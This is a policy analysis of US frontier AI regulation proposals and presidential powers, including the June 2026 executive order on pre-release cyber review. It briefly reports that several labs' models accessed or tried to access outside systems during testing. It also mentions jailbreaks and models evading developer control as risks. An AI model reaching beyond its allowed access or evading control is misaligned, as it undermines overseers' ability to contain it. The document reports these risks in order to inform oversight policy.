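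The Next Web also points out that a large laboratory already does everything on OpenAI's September list, so OpenAI gives up little by supporting it. A legal duty would still matter if the company later found one of these practices inconvenient. A bigger gap is that Lehane wants governments to agree on when development should slow or stop but names no authority that could order a company to do so. The June blueprint expressly denied that power to CAISI.

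### Anthropic: a power to block, limited by a court

Anthropic used to campaign mainly for transparency laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Disclosure would give lawmakers the evidence to write precise rules later. He thinks that evidence now exists, mostly because of what Mythos showed about software security.

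Amodei therefore wants rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would test frontier models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed the tests. Mythos is good evidence for the risk of cyberattacks. The case for the other risks relies more on forecasting, and Amodei writes only that biological risks "may soon follow".

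Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's CEO wanted Trump's order to go further and require tests. In his essay he is milder. He thanks the administration for the order and notes that Anthropic's own proposal, which he calls legislative, recommends more. After the June directive, Anthropic again asked for a "statutory process" in a statement quoted in Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*.

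Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and that also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each company would have to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and issue a report on its risks at least every six months. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted report, examine the company's most capable models and publish a review, including any disagreement with the company.

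The framework is less strict than the comparison with aircraft suggests. The FAA must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers, but the framework does not require a certificate for each new model. Instead, a government agency would review the reports and step in if documents were missing, if there was a finding that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. The agency could then seek fines, bar the company from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use.

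Anthropic offered lawmakers several ways to keep the agency in check. They could require the agency to sue instead of acting alone, or to rely on the four listed problems rather than its own view of the danger. They could also require it to hold equally capable models to the same standard, so that no developer gained or suffered for reasons unrelated to risk. That requirement would have helped Anthropic in June, when it had to withdraw two models over a jailbreak that it claimed also worked on other systems.

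In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill that settles some of these choices. Politico obtained the draft, and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes it. The draft would let the government block a model only to prevent a foreseeable, imminent disaster that would kill or severely injure over 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that evaded its developer's control.

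The procedure has three steps:

1. An independent evaluator, registered with the Commerce Department, periodically assesses the developer and its models.
2. If the evaluator finds an imminent risk of this kind, it must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
3. If Commerce officials want to suspend the model, they must ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia to order it. No other federal agency or officer may halt a model independently.

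The 72-hour limit applies only to the evaluator. A developer would still need to know how quickly the judge had to rule and what would happen to the model in the meantime. The June framework suggested fast-tracking such lawsuits or imposing temporary restrictions that would lapse unless a court upheld them.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft is in line with the June framework, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Court approval was one of the options in June, but the draft is narrower in other ways. In June, a "significant risk" of catastrophe was enough for the agency to seek a remedy, and imminence mattered only for temporary measures. The October draft requires imminence before the government can block anything. Its reported grounds for blocking a model also leave out automated research. In June, Anthropic's *Policy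 on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the framework, called for more power to block models than existing bills in Congress would give. The October draft gives the Commerce Secretary less power than the FRONTIER Act, under which he could suspend a model himself. The export controls introduced between June and October are a likely reason for the change.

The damage thresholds in Anthropic's draft resemble those in California's S.B. 53, but they determine when the government may act, while S.B. 53 uses them to define which risks a company must disclose. Under the draft, the government could not block a model that an evaluator expected to help criminals shut down a hospital network, if the shutdown would cost $300 million and cause no serious injuries. Requiring that harm be imminent causes another difficulty, because an evaluator can often show that a model is able to help with an attack without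 knowing whether anyone is about to try one. By the time an attack is plainly imminent, the model may have been in use for months.

Anthropic can reply that a lower bar would let officials stop a model on weak grounds. Under its draft, Lutnick would have had to persuade a judge that the June jailbreak created an imminent danger on this scale, and there is little public evidence that it did. Yet the draft might not have prevented his directive, which required licences for foreign access but did not order a shutdown. That would depend on whether the law counted a licence requirement as halting a model. It is also unclear whether a rule about suspensions would cover a request from the White House, which is all that OpenAI received.

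The evaluators' pay is another weak point. Developers could pay them directly as long as the fee did not depend on the result, but an evaluator that hopes to be hired again still has a reason to go easy on its client. Anthropic's June framework had called this problem "evaluator shopping" and suggested that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

Newsquawk, citing Punchbowl, reported in July that disagreements with Anthropic had delayed a bill by Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. The dispute was reportedly over whether the law should only require companies to disclose risks or also give the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions.

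### Google DeepMind: a standards body paid for by the industry

Hassabis wants a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization funded by American brokers that regulates them under the supervision of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission. Frontier laboratories would at first share their models with the new body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) reports that the body would develop benchmarks for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity. Its reviews could later become a condition of market access.

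The body Hassabis proposes could also coordinate a slowdown in development if tests revealed major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). A company that fears losing ground to its rivals may be more willing to pause if they pause too. But competitors that agree to hold back products risk violating antitrust law. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks the government for "legal certainty" that developers may work together on safety, and Hassabis's body would probably need the same assurance.

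Several of Hassabis's rivals praised his plan, including Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Elon Musk. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent". Three days after Hassabis published it, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved in developing (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Council on Foreign Relations). Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of 2026. In September, OpenAI promised to work with other frontier laboratories on voluntary standards, with or without the government.

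The White House Accord at the end of that month created no shared body or common test. For a developer worried about unequal treatment, the most useful part of Hassabis's plan was a common set of benchmarks, which would have let outsiders compare different companies' models.

A voluntary body could start quickly and might survive a change of President more easily than an executive order. But FINRA can discipline brokers because federal law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join it. Without a comparable law, an AI developer that disliked a test result could leave. The government could also disregard a good result, since the Commerce Secretary could still restrict a model by letter after it had passed every test the industry had agreed on.

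### Altman's international forum

Altman's proposal in the Financial Times is broader and vaguer. He wants "a US-led international forum" that would set standards, analyse AI's capabilities and risks, and give the technology to countries and companies that follow the rules. Axios compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Countries would have a reason to comply, since they could otherwise lose access to American models.

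At a closed lunch during the G7 summit in France on 17 June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition on AI standards, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested that members cooperate on access to frontier models and on trade in chips, and that the coalition exclude China.

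Altman proposed his forum at an awkward time, when the export controls on Anthropic's models were five days old and still in force. The forum would offer other countries access in return for good behaviour, and few would accept if one American official could withdraw that access without notice. It therefore depends on predictable rules in the United States. In his July post, Lehane similarly calls national legislation critical to any international framework.

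### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who tests? | Who can stop a release? | What triggers the duty? | Order or statute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June to September 2026 | CAISI before release, with private auditors and assessors at intervals | The developer. CAISI can only recommend changes. | Release of one of the most capable models, once CAISI has the capacity | Both: a statute for binding duties, and executive action on testing in the meantime |
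| Anthropic, June 2026 framework | The developer and an independent evaluator | A government agency, possibly only through a court | More than 10^25 training operations, plus high AI revenue or research spending | Statute |
| Anthropic, October 2026 draft bill | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, at the request of the Commerce Department | Periodic assessment. A finding of imminent risk starts the 72-hour limit. | Statute |
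| Google DeepMind, July 2026 | An industry-funded standards body under federal oversight | Nobody at first. The body could later control access to the market. | A planned release by a company that has agreed to take part | Neither at first |
| Altman's international forum | Experts working for the forum | The forum could withhold technology from those who break its rules | A country's or company's decision to join | International agreement, with a US statute as its foundation |

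OpenAI's domestic plan would not let its evaluator block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the blueprint, stresses this limit and how sharply Anthropic's plan differs on the point. Axios is therefore wrong to describe all three chief executives' plans as bodies that can limit access to dangerous models. Anthropic's framework would let lawmakers start with lighter powers and strengthen them later, whereas Axios describes Amodei as wanting a federal agency that could block models from its first day.

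OpenAI's plan makes the release date easier to predict, as long as nobody outside CAISI interferes. But its recommendations on CAISI would not stop the Commerce Secretary from sending another export control letter. Anthropic's October draft addresses such interference more directly by giving the decision to a judge and telling other officials not to intervene. A developer might reasonably want a deadline for tests and a limit on who can intervene, and Congress could include both in one law.

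### Objections from industry and from safety groups

Some technology leaders doubt that new rules are needed. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, points to market incentives and legal liability. A company whose model causes serious harm can expect to lose customers and face lawsuits, so it already has good reasons to be careful. These incentives work best when the people harmed are customers, or when they can prove who was responsible and the company can afford to compensate them. But a cyberattack or an epidemic could hurt millions of people who had never used the model, and cost more than any developer could pay.

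The incidents of 2026 give some support to both sides. The Next Web notes that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all accessed outside systems, or tried to, during testing. The prospect of lawsuits and bad publicity had not prevented this. But none of the incidents caused a catastrophe. A mandatory test before release might not have prevented them either, because they happened while the companies were still developing or evaluating their models. OpenAI's proposed rules on monitoring and notification would address this problem better than its proposed CAISI evaluation.

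Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disputed Amodei's warnings about AI in 2025 and argued that developers make the technology safer by working in the open, where others can examine their work. Outside scrutiny does find flaws that a company misses, and the publication duties in Anthropic's framework would produce more of it. But a developer that releases a model openly by publishing its weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot take them back if someone later discovers a dangerous ability.

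In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain rules that suited it. NDTV reports that critics close to the White House repeated the charge in September 2026 and argued that the rules would protect the largest companies and raise costs for smaller ones. Anthropic and OpenAI would both exempt small developers, but that does not answer the more general objection that companies should not write the rules that govern them. The News International raises this objection to the October draft, whose high thresholds would protect its author.

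A coalition of safety groups shares that suspicion but draws the opposite conclusion. In a September letter, the groups asked the government to set the standards. If the companies fund the body that writes the tests, they can press it to write tests that their models will pass. The developers partly agree. Lehane describes industry standards as a complement to mandatory federal rules, and Anthropic's framework says that a government agency would ideally do the evaluators' job. But the government does not yet have enough people to test every frontier model, and many of those who know how to do it work for the developers.

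## What can an executive order require, and how long does it last?

OpenAI wants the President to start on common rules before Congress acts. He can do part of this by executive order, because the heads of federal agencies work for him. For example, he could tell the Commerce Department to test every frontier model that a company submits and to finish within 30 days. He could require Anthropic or OpenAI to submit a model only if the Constitution or a statute gave him the power to do so. Any order that binds private companies must rely on such a power and stay within its limits.

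Most orders also end with a standard clause under which they create no rights enforceable in court. If an order gave the Commerce Department 30 days to test a developer's model and the test took 90, the developer could complain to the White House but could not sue for breach of the order, so its timetable would depend on how much the President cared about the deadline.

### The steel mills case

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman expected a strike to stop steel production. He ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The owners sued Sawyer, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no power to seize the mills. Judges now rely mainly on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorts a President's actions by what Congress has done:

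- Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication. The President is then at his strongest, because he has Congress's powers as well as his own.
- Congress has neither authorised the action nor ruled it out. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the result is likely to depend on events more than on theory.
- The action goes against the will of Congress. The President's power is then at its "lowest ebb", and he wins only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot limit.

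Jackson considered the seizure contrary to the will of Congress, which had provided other procedures for such disputes and had decided in 1947 not to authorize seizure.

Suppose Trump ordered that nobody may release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations until CAISI has tested and approved it. In spring 2026, his economic adviser Kevin Hassett said he was studying a similar order, under which companies would release models only "after they've been proven safe", according to CSIS. Compliance with the order Trump signed in June was voluntary.

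To defend a compulsory version, the government would first argue that Congress had authorised it. That argument could succeed, but it would be difficult. No federal statute expressly makes a developer wait for permission to release a model, so government lawyers would have to rely on an older, more general law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency could claim a new power of great economic and political importance. Judges disagree about how far this requirement applies to the President himself, or to national security.

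Without a statute, Trump would have to rely on his own powers as commander in chief. A model that can break into military networks would give him a better case than an ordinary product. But Truman made a similar argument about steel for weapons, during a war, and lost. Developers would also argue that Congress has set limits on several of the powers discussed below, so an order that ignored those limits would go against the will of Congress. The FRONTIER Act would support that argument less, because Congress lets most bills die without deciding anything about them.

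Jackson's categories concern only the balance of power between the President and Congress. A developer could also argue that compulsory approval, whether required by executive order or by statute, violates freedom of speech. In a 2000 case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but the courts have not settled whether it protects a model's weights.

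### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) allows the President to direct and subsidise private industry for national defence. He can require a company to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work, the power Hegseth threatened to use on Anthropic in February. This power is poorly suited to safety review before release, which requires a company to hold a model back rather than supply it. The President must also find that the material is "scarce and critical", according to the Congressional Research Service's report *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A model that its developer can copy at will is not obviously scarce, though the computing power needed to run it may be.

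The Act's power to gather information is more useful. Section 705, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the President demand reports, inspect "premises or property" and take sworn testimony from any person. Officials could use it to obtain the results of a developer's own safety tests, its records of jailbreaks and an account of how it protects its model weights.

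It is less clear whether officials could use section 705 to run their own tests. The government could argue that a model on a company's servers is property open to inspection, but a judge might reply that looking at property is very different from making its owner provide access for weeks of experiments. Under the DPA, a President could probably compel disclosure and might be able to compel testing, but could not make a developer wait for approval, because section 705 contains no power to forbid a release.

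The information must also be "necessary or appropriate" to enforcing or administering the Act. Critics of President Biden's use of section 705 for AI could object that safety tests on a commercial chatbot have little to do with defence production. The government's best answer is a 2003 amendment, recorded in notes to the U.S. Code, that allows the President to collect information for studies of how well American industry can support national defence. The Act also defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure. Because Mythos is good at finding software vulnerabilities, the connection between AI safety tests and national defence is easier to argue now than it was in 2023.

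A company that thinks a demand goes too far can sue the agency, or it can refuse the subpoena and make its case when the government asks a court to enforce it. It might also cite a clause in section 705 that requires officials to first make sure that no other agency already has adequate data. If CAISI already held the test results under a voluntary agreement, a demand for them would be hard to justify. The maximum fine for refusing is $10,000, which is negligible for a frontier developer, but wilful refusal can also bring up to a year in prison.

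The Defense Production Act is in force in early December 2026, but most of it expires on 11 December. Congress has to renew these powers regularly and has done so at least 53 times since 1950. They lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress then revived them until 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). A defence bill in December 2025 extended them to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). The latest extension is one sentence in a long spending bill (Congressional Record, 2026). Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

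Government funding runs out on the same day. The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) predicts either a large package or more short extensions for the programmes that expire with it, and does not rule out a partial shutdown. If the DPA lapses, the President may still have the power to gather information, because section 705 grants it for two years after the Act stops being in effect. But section 705 is not among the provisions exempt from expiry. A company could argue that an expired section cannot extend itself, and the government could reply that the two-year period would otherwise have no effect.

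A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to 2031 and raise the maximum fine to $100,000. It would also stop the government from putting its contracts ahead of others except in declared emergencies and disasters. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but the Congressional Research Service found no matching Senate bill as of August.

Presidents of both parties have used the DPA for more and more purposes. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) criticises the law as a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy. On 22 October, Trump declared oil production and refining essential to national defence so that he could subsidise them (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*). These precedents would help him less with AI than they seem to, because a company that has to delay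 a product has a reason to go to court, unlike one that receives a subsidy.

### Federal purchasing

The government can choose what it buys, so an order could tell agencies to use only models that have passed a CAISI evaluation. OpenAI's blueprint recommends a similar rule. Trump already set conditions of this kind in July 2025, when he ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet his standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. That order did not regulate what developers sell to anyone else.

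To influence a contractor's other business, a President has to rely on a 1949 statute that lets him set policies for economical and efficient purchasing. Courts have asked for a real connection between a contract condition and that goal, but have applied this test inconsistently. In 1979, the D.C. Circuit let President Carter require contractors to follow his limits on wages and prices, since lower prices would save the government money. When President Biden required contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19 in 2021, three federal appeals courts ruled against him and one ruled for him. He withdrew the requirement in 2023, before the Supreme Court had resolved the disagreement.

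On these precedents, a President could safely require a test of any model that an agency is about to buy. The legal case for making contractors submit every model they plan to release to anyone would be much weaker. The power does not cover developers with no federal business, and a developer that finds the terms too burdensome can give up its government customers. A developer that objects to a condition can file a bid protest, the usual way to challenge the terms of a federal purchase, or sue the officials who apply it. The D.C. Circuit's ruling on Anthropic's supply chain designation makes refusal riskier, because the Pentagon may do more than buy from another company.

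### Export control

An order could direct the Commerce Department to require licences for sending a model's weights abroad or releasing them to foreign persons, and officials could attach security conditions to each licence. This power could not stop a purely domestic release, and the regulations generally do not cover technology that a developer has already published. It is also doubtful that the power covers customers who only send questions to a model. The directive on Anthropic's models raised that issue and left it open. A company's options in court are narrower here than under the other two powers because of the exemption in the Export Control Reform Act.

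A President could make this power more predictable by having the department publish a general rule instead of sending letters to individual companies. The department issued such a rule in January 2025, in the last days of Biden's term, requiring licences to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could have told from the text whether the rule covered its model, which Anthropic could not do in June 2026.

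### The test case: Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which covered AI policy from civil rights to immigration. It used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to require developers to tell the government about any current or planned training of a covered model, their physical and digital security, who owned and held the model's weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. According to Axios, these tests included attempts to jailbreak the model.

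The order set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 in 2023, and outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, at about a fifth of that. But the reporting duty also applied to companies that were still planning a model above the threshold. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them as well.

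The Commerce Department had 90 days to impose the duty, and the White House announced in late January 2024 that the department had begun to do so. In September 2024, the department proposed a permanent rule. It would have required companies to report every quarter on current work and work planned for the next six months, and to answer officials' follow-up questions within 30 days. The department expected the rule to affect no more than about 15 companies. It took comments until October but had not issued a final rule when Trump returned to office.

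Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. Three days later, he told officials to review what agencies had done under it and to undo whatever conflicted with his own policy. The order had lasted 448 days. The reporting duty had lasted 358 days, counted from the 90-day deadline on 28 January 2024, and a frontier model can take longer than that to plan, train and release.

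Developers had to change very little while the duty was in force. They had to prepare reports and track how much computing power their planned models would need. Seven leading companies had already promised the White House in July 2023 to test their models for dangerous abilities before release. The order did not require a model to pass any test or let officials delay a launch. Republicans and much of the industry nevertheless saw Biden's use of the DPA as an overreach, according to Axios. No court ruled on whether they were right, so another President who tried the same thing would face the same doubt.

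The missing reports might have been some help to officials in June 2026, when they had to judge how serious the jailbreak of Anthropic's model was. They could have compared it with another 17 months of test results from several companies. But they would still have needed a scale of severity, and Biden's order did not set one. A company could have reported the flaw in full and still not known whether it was bad enough to justify restrictions.

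### The case for acting by order

The main advantage of an executive order is speed. Biden's reporting requirement was first used three months after he signed the order, and the June 2026 order produced a testing framework in about two months, although the government kept the text secret. Congress has debated AI safety for years without passing a comprehensive law. Asad Ramzanali, a former Biden technology official, told Axios that he thought the Trump administration's efforts were right in the circumstances, which he blamed on years of inaction. If a dangerous model is weeks from release, a flawed procedure already in place may well be more useful than a better one that Congress has yet to pass.

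Orders are also easier to correct than statutes. Biden's order defined a reportable computing cluster partly by the speed of the connections between its machines, with a threshold of 100 gigabits per second. Less than a year later, the Commerce Department proposed raising the threshold to 300. If Congress had written the first number into a statute without letting an agency change it, the department would have needed a new law. Because AI changes so fast, some of the numbers in any rule will soon be wrong. But easy correction also creates uncertainty for developers, who can't tell whether a revision will be a technical adjustment or a change of policy until they see it.

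An order can also direct the intelligence agencies to start testing models against classified knowledge at once. These agencies know which attacks foreign governments are attempting and which defences work, and they can use that knowledge without publishing it. A statute could give them the same task, but the President can assign it in a day and reassign it if the first agency does badly. The government has less expertise in AI itself. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute told Axios that fewer than one in a hundred people with AI doctorates go into government. An order can move existing experts between agencies, but it cannot pay for many new ones without money from Congress.

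One argument against executive orders is that a President can exempt one company as quickly as he made the rule, without agreement from anyone outside the executive branch. Even developers that like the current terms have to consider how a less friendly President would use the same powers. Another argument is that an order can use only existing powers, so it tends to regulate whatever they cover. Biden could require reports because the Defense Production Act authorized him to collect information, whether or not reports were what AI safety most needed.

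### How far an order can be made to last

A President can make a policy harder to undo by having an agency turn it into a rule. If the Commerce Department had finished its reporting rule before January 2025, revoking Biden's order would not have removed the rule. Officials would have needed a second rulemaking to repeal it.

A finished agency rule can still lose its effect. Under the Congressional Review Act, a new Congress can cancel rules from the last months of the old one with simple majorities and the President's signature, and the agency may not then issue a substantially similar rule. A reporting rule finished in late 2024 could have been cancelled this way. A rule that depends on the Defense Production Act is also at risk whenever that law lapses. Officials can also stop enforcing a rule. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the export rule on model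 weights, two days before companies had to comply with most of it.

Contracts can keep a policy in place after an election. CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI survived the end of Biden's order because both sides still wanted them, although the new administration renegotiated the terms. But the government can usually end a purchasing contract for its own convenience. In 1965, President Johnson ordered federal contractors to take affirmative action against discrimination in employment. Agencies wrote the duty into contracts, the Labor Department issued detailed regulations, and large companies set up personnel offices to meet it. Presidents of both parties kept the order for 59 years, until Trump revoked it on his second day back in office.

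An executive order is more likely to last if it organises the government's own work in a way that every President finds useful. Agency heads still use the Defense Production Act under an order that President Obama signed in 2012, although Trump has since taken office twice. An order that set out which agency tests frontier models, and how other agencies share their results with it, might last for the same reason. An order that imposed duties on companies would be more likely to be revoked, because a new President could please those companies by removing it.

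Parts of a revoked order can also survive in later legislation. American bills on frontier AI often define the companies they cover by training compute, an approach that CSIS traces to Biden's order. A developer that counted its training operations for the Commerce Department in 2024 could use the same count for California's S.B. 53.

Companies also continued to show their models to the government, but the terms they sought changed. Biden's order had required them to share their test results and gave them nothing in exchange. In March 2025, less than two months after the order was revoked, OpenAI proposed that developers share models voluntarily and receive relief from state rules in return, Insurance Journal reported. An executive order alone probably could not give them that relief.

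## Has the June 2026 executive order made federal review predictable?

The June 2026 order has made federal review slightly more predictable. Developers now know that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the review covers, and that the government wants access to them for up to 30 days. They still do not know how good at hacking a model must be to be covered, what officials will do if the results worry them, or whether another agency will intervene afterwards. Because participation is voluntary, the order avoids most disputes over presidential power but leaves the government's compulsory powers unchanged.

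### The text of the order

Executive Order 14409 addresses only cyber risks. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, requires agencies to build a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered on that ground. Training compute is not a criterion either, so a developer cannot tell from its own records whether its model is covered.

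The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work. They must consult the Commerce Department through NIST, the parent body of CAISI. The NSA director then decides whether a particular model is covered, after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser. The order does not require the director to consult Commerce on that decision, even though Commerce tests models through CAISI and can restrict them by an export control letter.

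Under the order, developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners", meaning organisations that get a model early, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Many descriptions of the order, including King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, instead give the government up to 30 days before the model's public release. The public release comes after the release to partners, and the order does not limit how long after. The 30 days are also not a deadline for a decision, because the order does not ask the government to approve or reject anything.

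The window was a compromise. The draft that Trump declined to sign in May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. Trump said at the time that he declined because he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, as PBS's *Trump signs executive order* reports. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new medicines before sale. Lennett points out that both the May draft and the signed order rule out such an approval requirement.

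"Voluntary" means that a developer may decline to ask whether its model is covered, refuse to hand the model over, or choose its early customers itself. Section 3 also states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. But that limit applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order, without breaching the order.

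### The unpublished framework

A White House official said the administration had completed the framework by its 1 August deadline. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials went through it on 4 August with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Reports differ on how much the leading developers already knew. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, while Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that they had not seen the details before the meeting. Both could be right if officials changed the draft after the companies commented.

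The publicly known details of the framework come from unnamed people who were briefed on the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose a "national security risk", but does not clearly define either term. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. A group of officials from different parts of the administration would review the models in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used them.

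Employees would have limited access during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interprets "employees" as the developer's own staff. If she is right, the framework would restrict companies' internal use of unreleased models, which many earlier proposals for AI rules overlooked. The limits might also make it harder for engineers to fix the faults the government finds.

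The order does not distinguish between open and closed models, but the framework excludes open ones, so their developers have an unusually clear answer about whether federal review applies to them. Nolan reports that some are still unhappy because customers may prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval. The framework also does not cover the Chinese open models that most worry Washington. The exclusion is hard to justify on safety grounds, since a developer cannot take back an open model after releasing it.

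OpenAI's Astra is the clearest case of a model reviewed after August. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at its "critical" level of cyber capability. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman calls the review a "productive process", but the published accounts do not show how long it took. Google said in July that the government had seen its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, but the framework did not exist then. CBS News notes that neither the companies nor the administration has to publish results or even disclose that a review took place, so other models may have been reviewed without an announcement. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether officials keep to 30 days.

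The framework's secrecy has drawn opposition. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by early September a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for the framework to be published. Federal agencies were also facing a lawsuit, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. Asked about this, the White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

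A columnist in Semafor's *View* offers a better defence of the secrecy. He argues that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so the government has no finished test to hide. In his account, the review mainly gives officials a head start on new cyber attack and defence abilities, which they would want to keep private anyway. This is a good reason to keep results secret, but a weaker one for withholding the definition of a covered model, which would tell an attacker very little. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* proposes withholding only details that could help an attacker.

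### One model from notice to release

A hypothetical medium-sized American company has a closed model that is very good at finding software vulnerabilities. The company was not at the August meeting. It hopes to release the model to a few selected customers on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April.

1. The company asks whether its model is covered. The order allows developers to ask while a model is still in development, but does not name an office to contact. A company that attended the August meeting probably has someone to call.

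2. The NSA director decides. The company cannot predict the answer, because the benchmark is classified, and the director has no deadline. An early answer may also become out of date, since more training can make the model better at hacking. If the company waits until the model is nearly finished, as officials reportedly prefer, it may learn that the model is covered only weeks before launch.

3. The government gets access. To allow the full 30 days, the company must hand the model over by 30 January. The order does not specify what happens if officials start late or ask for more time. The company may go ahead on 1 March because the process is voluntary, but it would be doing so against the wishes of agencies that can make its life difficult.

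4. Officials report what they found, or perhaps they do not. They are to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The benchmark measures how capable a model is, so a high score makes the model covered but does not mean that it has failed. The order contains no pass mark for safeguards and no list of changes that would satisfy the government.

5. The company and the government choose the trusted partners. Neither side has a final say under the text, and the order sets no criteria. Officials might object to a foreign bank on the company's list, or propose twenty American utilities that the company has never dealt with. The order also sets no limit on how long access stays restricted to partners, so the company cannot be sure of 1 April.

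6. The company releases the model to the public. It needs no permission under the order, and gets no protection either. Anthropic had reportedly worked with the government to find flaws in Fable, and officials raised no objection when it announced the release, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. The Commerce Department restricted the model anyway. A company that completes every step above could receive the same letter.

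The company could lawfully shorten the process by skipping every step before the last. Its launch date would then depend entirely on whether officials decided to use another power.

### The order on the six questions

| Question | What the order and framework provide | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule cover this model? | A classified cyber benchmark, and reported definitions that leave the main terms open. Open models are excluded. | Poor for closed models, good for open ones |
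| What test must it pass? | A measurement of capability, with no pass mark. | Poor |
| Who decides, and can the company challenge the decision? | The NSA director decides on coverage. No official is responsible for release, and the order creates no right to sue. | Partial |
| How long does it take? | Up to 30 days of access before partners receive the model. No limit on the coverage decision or on the partner stage. | Partial |
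| Will the rule hold next year? | The President can change or revoke the order alone. Officials can change the framework without telling the public. | Poor |
| Do rivals face the same rule? | All closed developers have the same option to take part, but only some have seen the terms. No criteria for choosing partners. | Poor |

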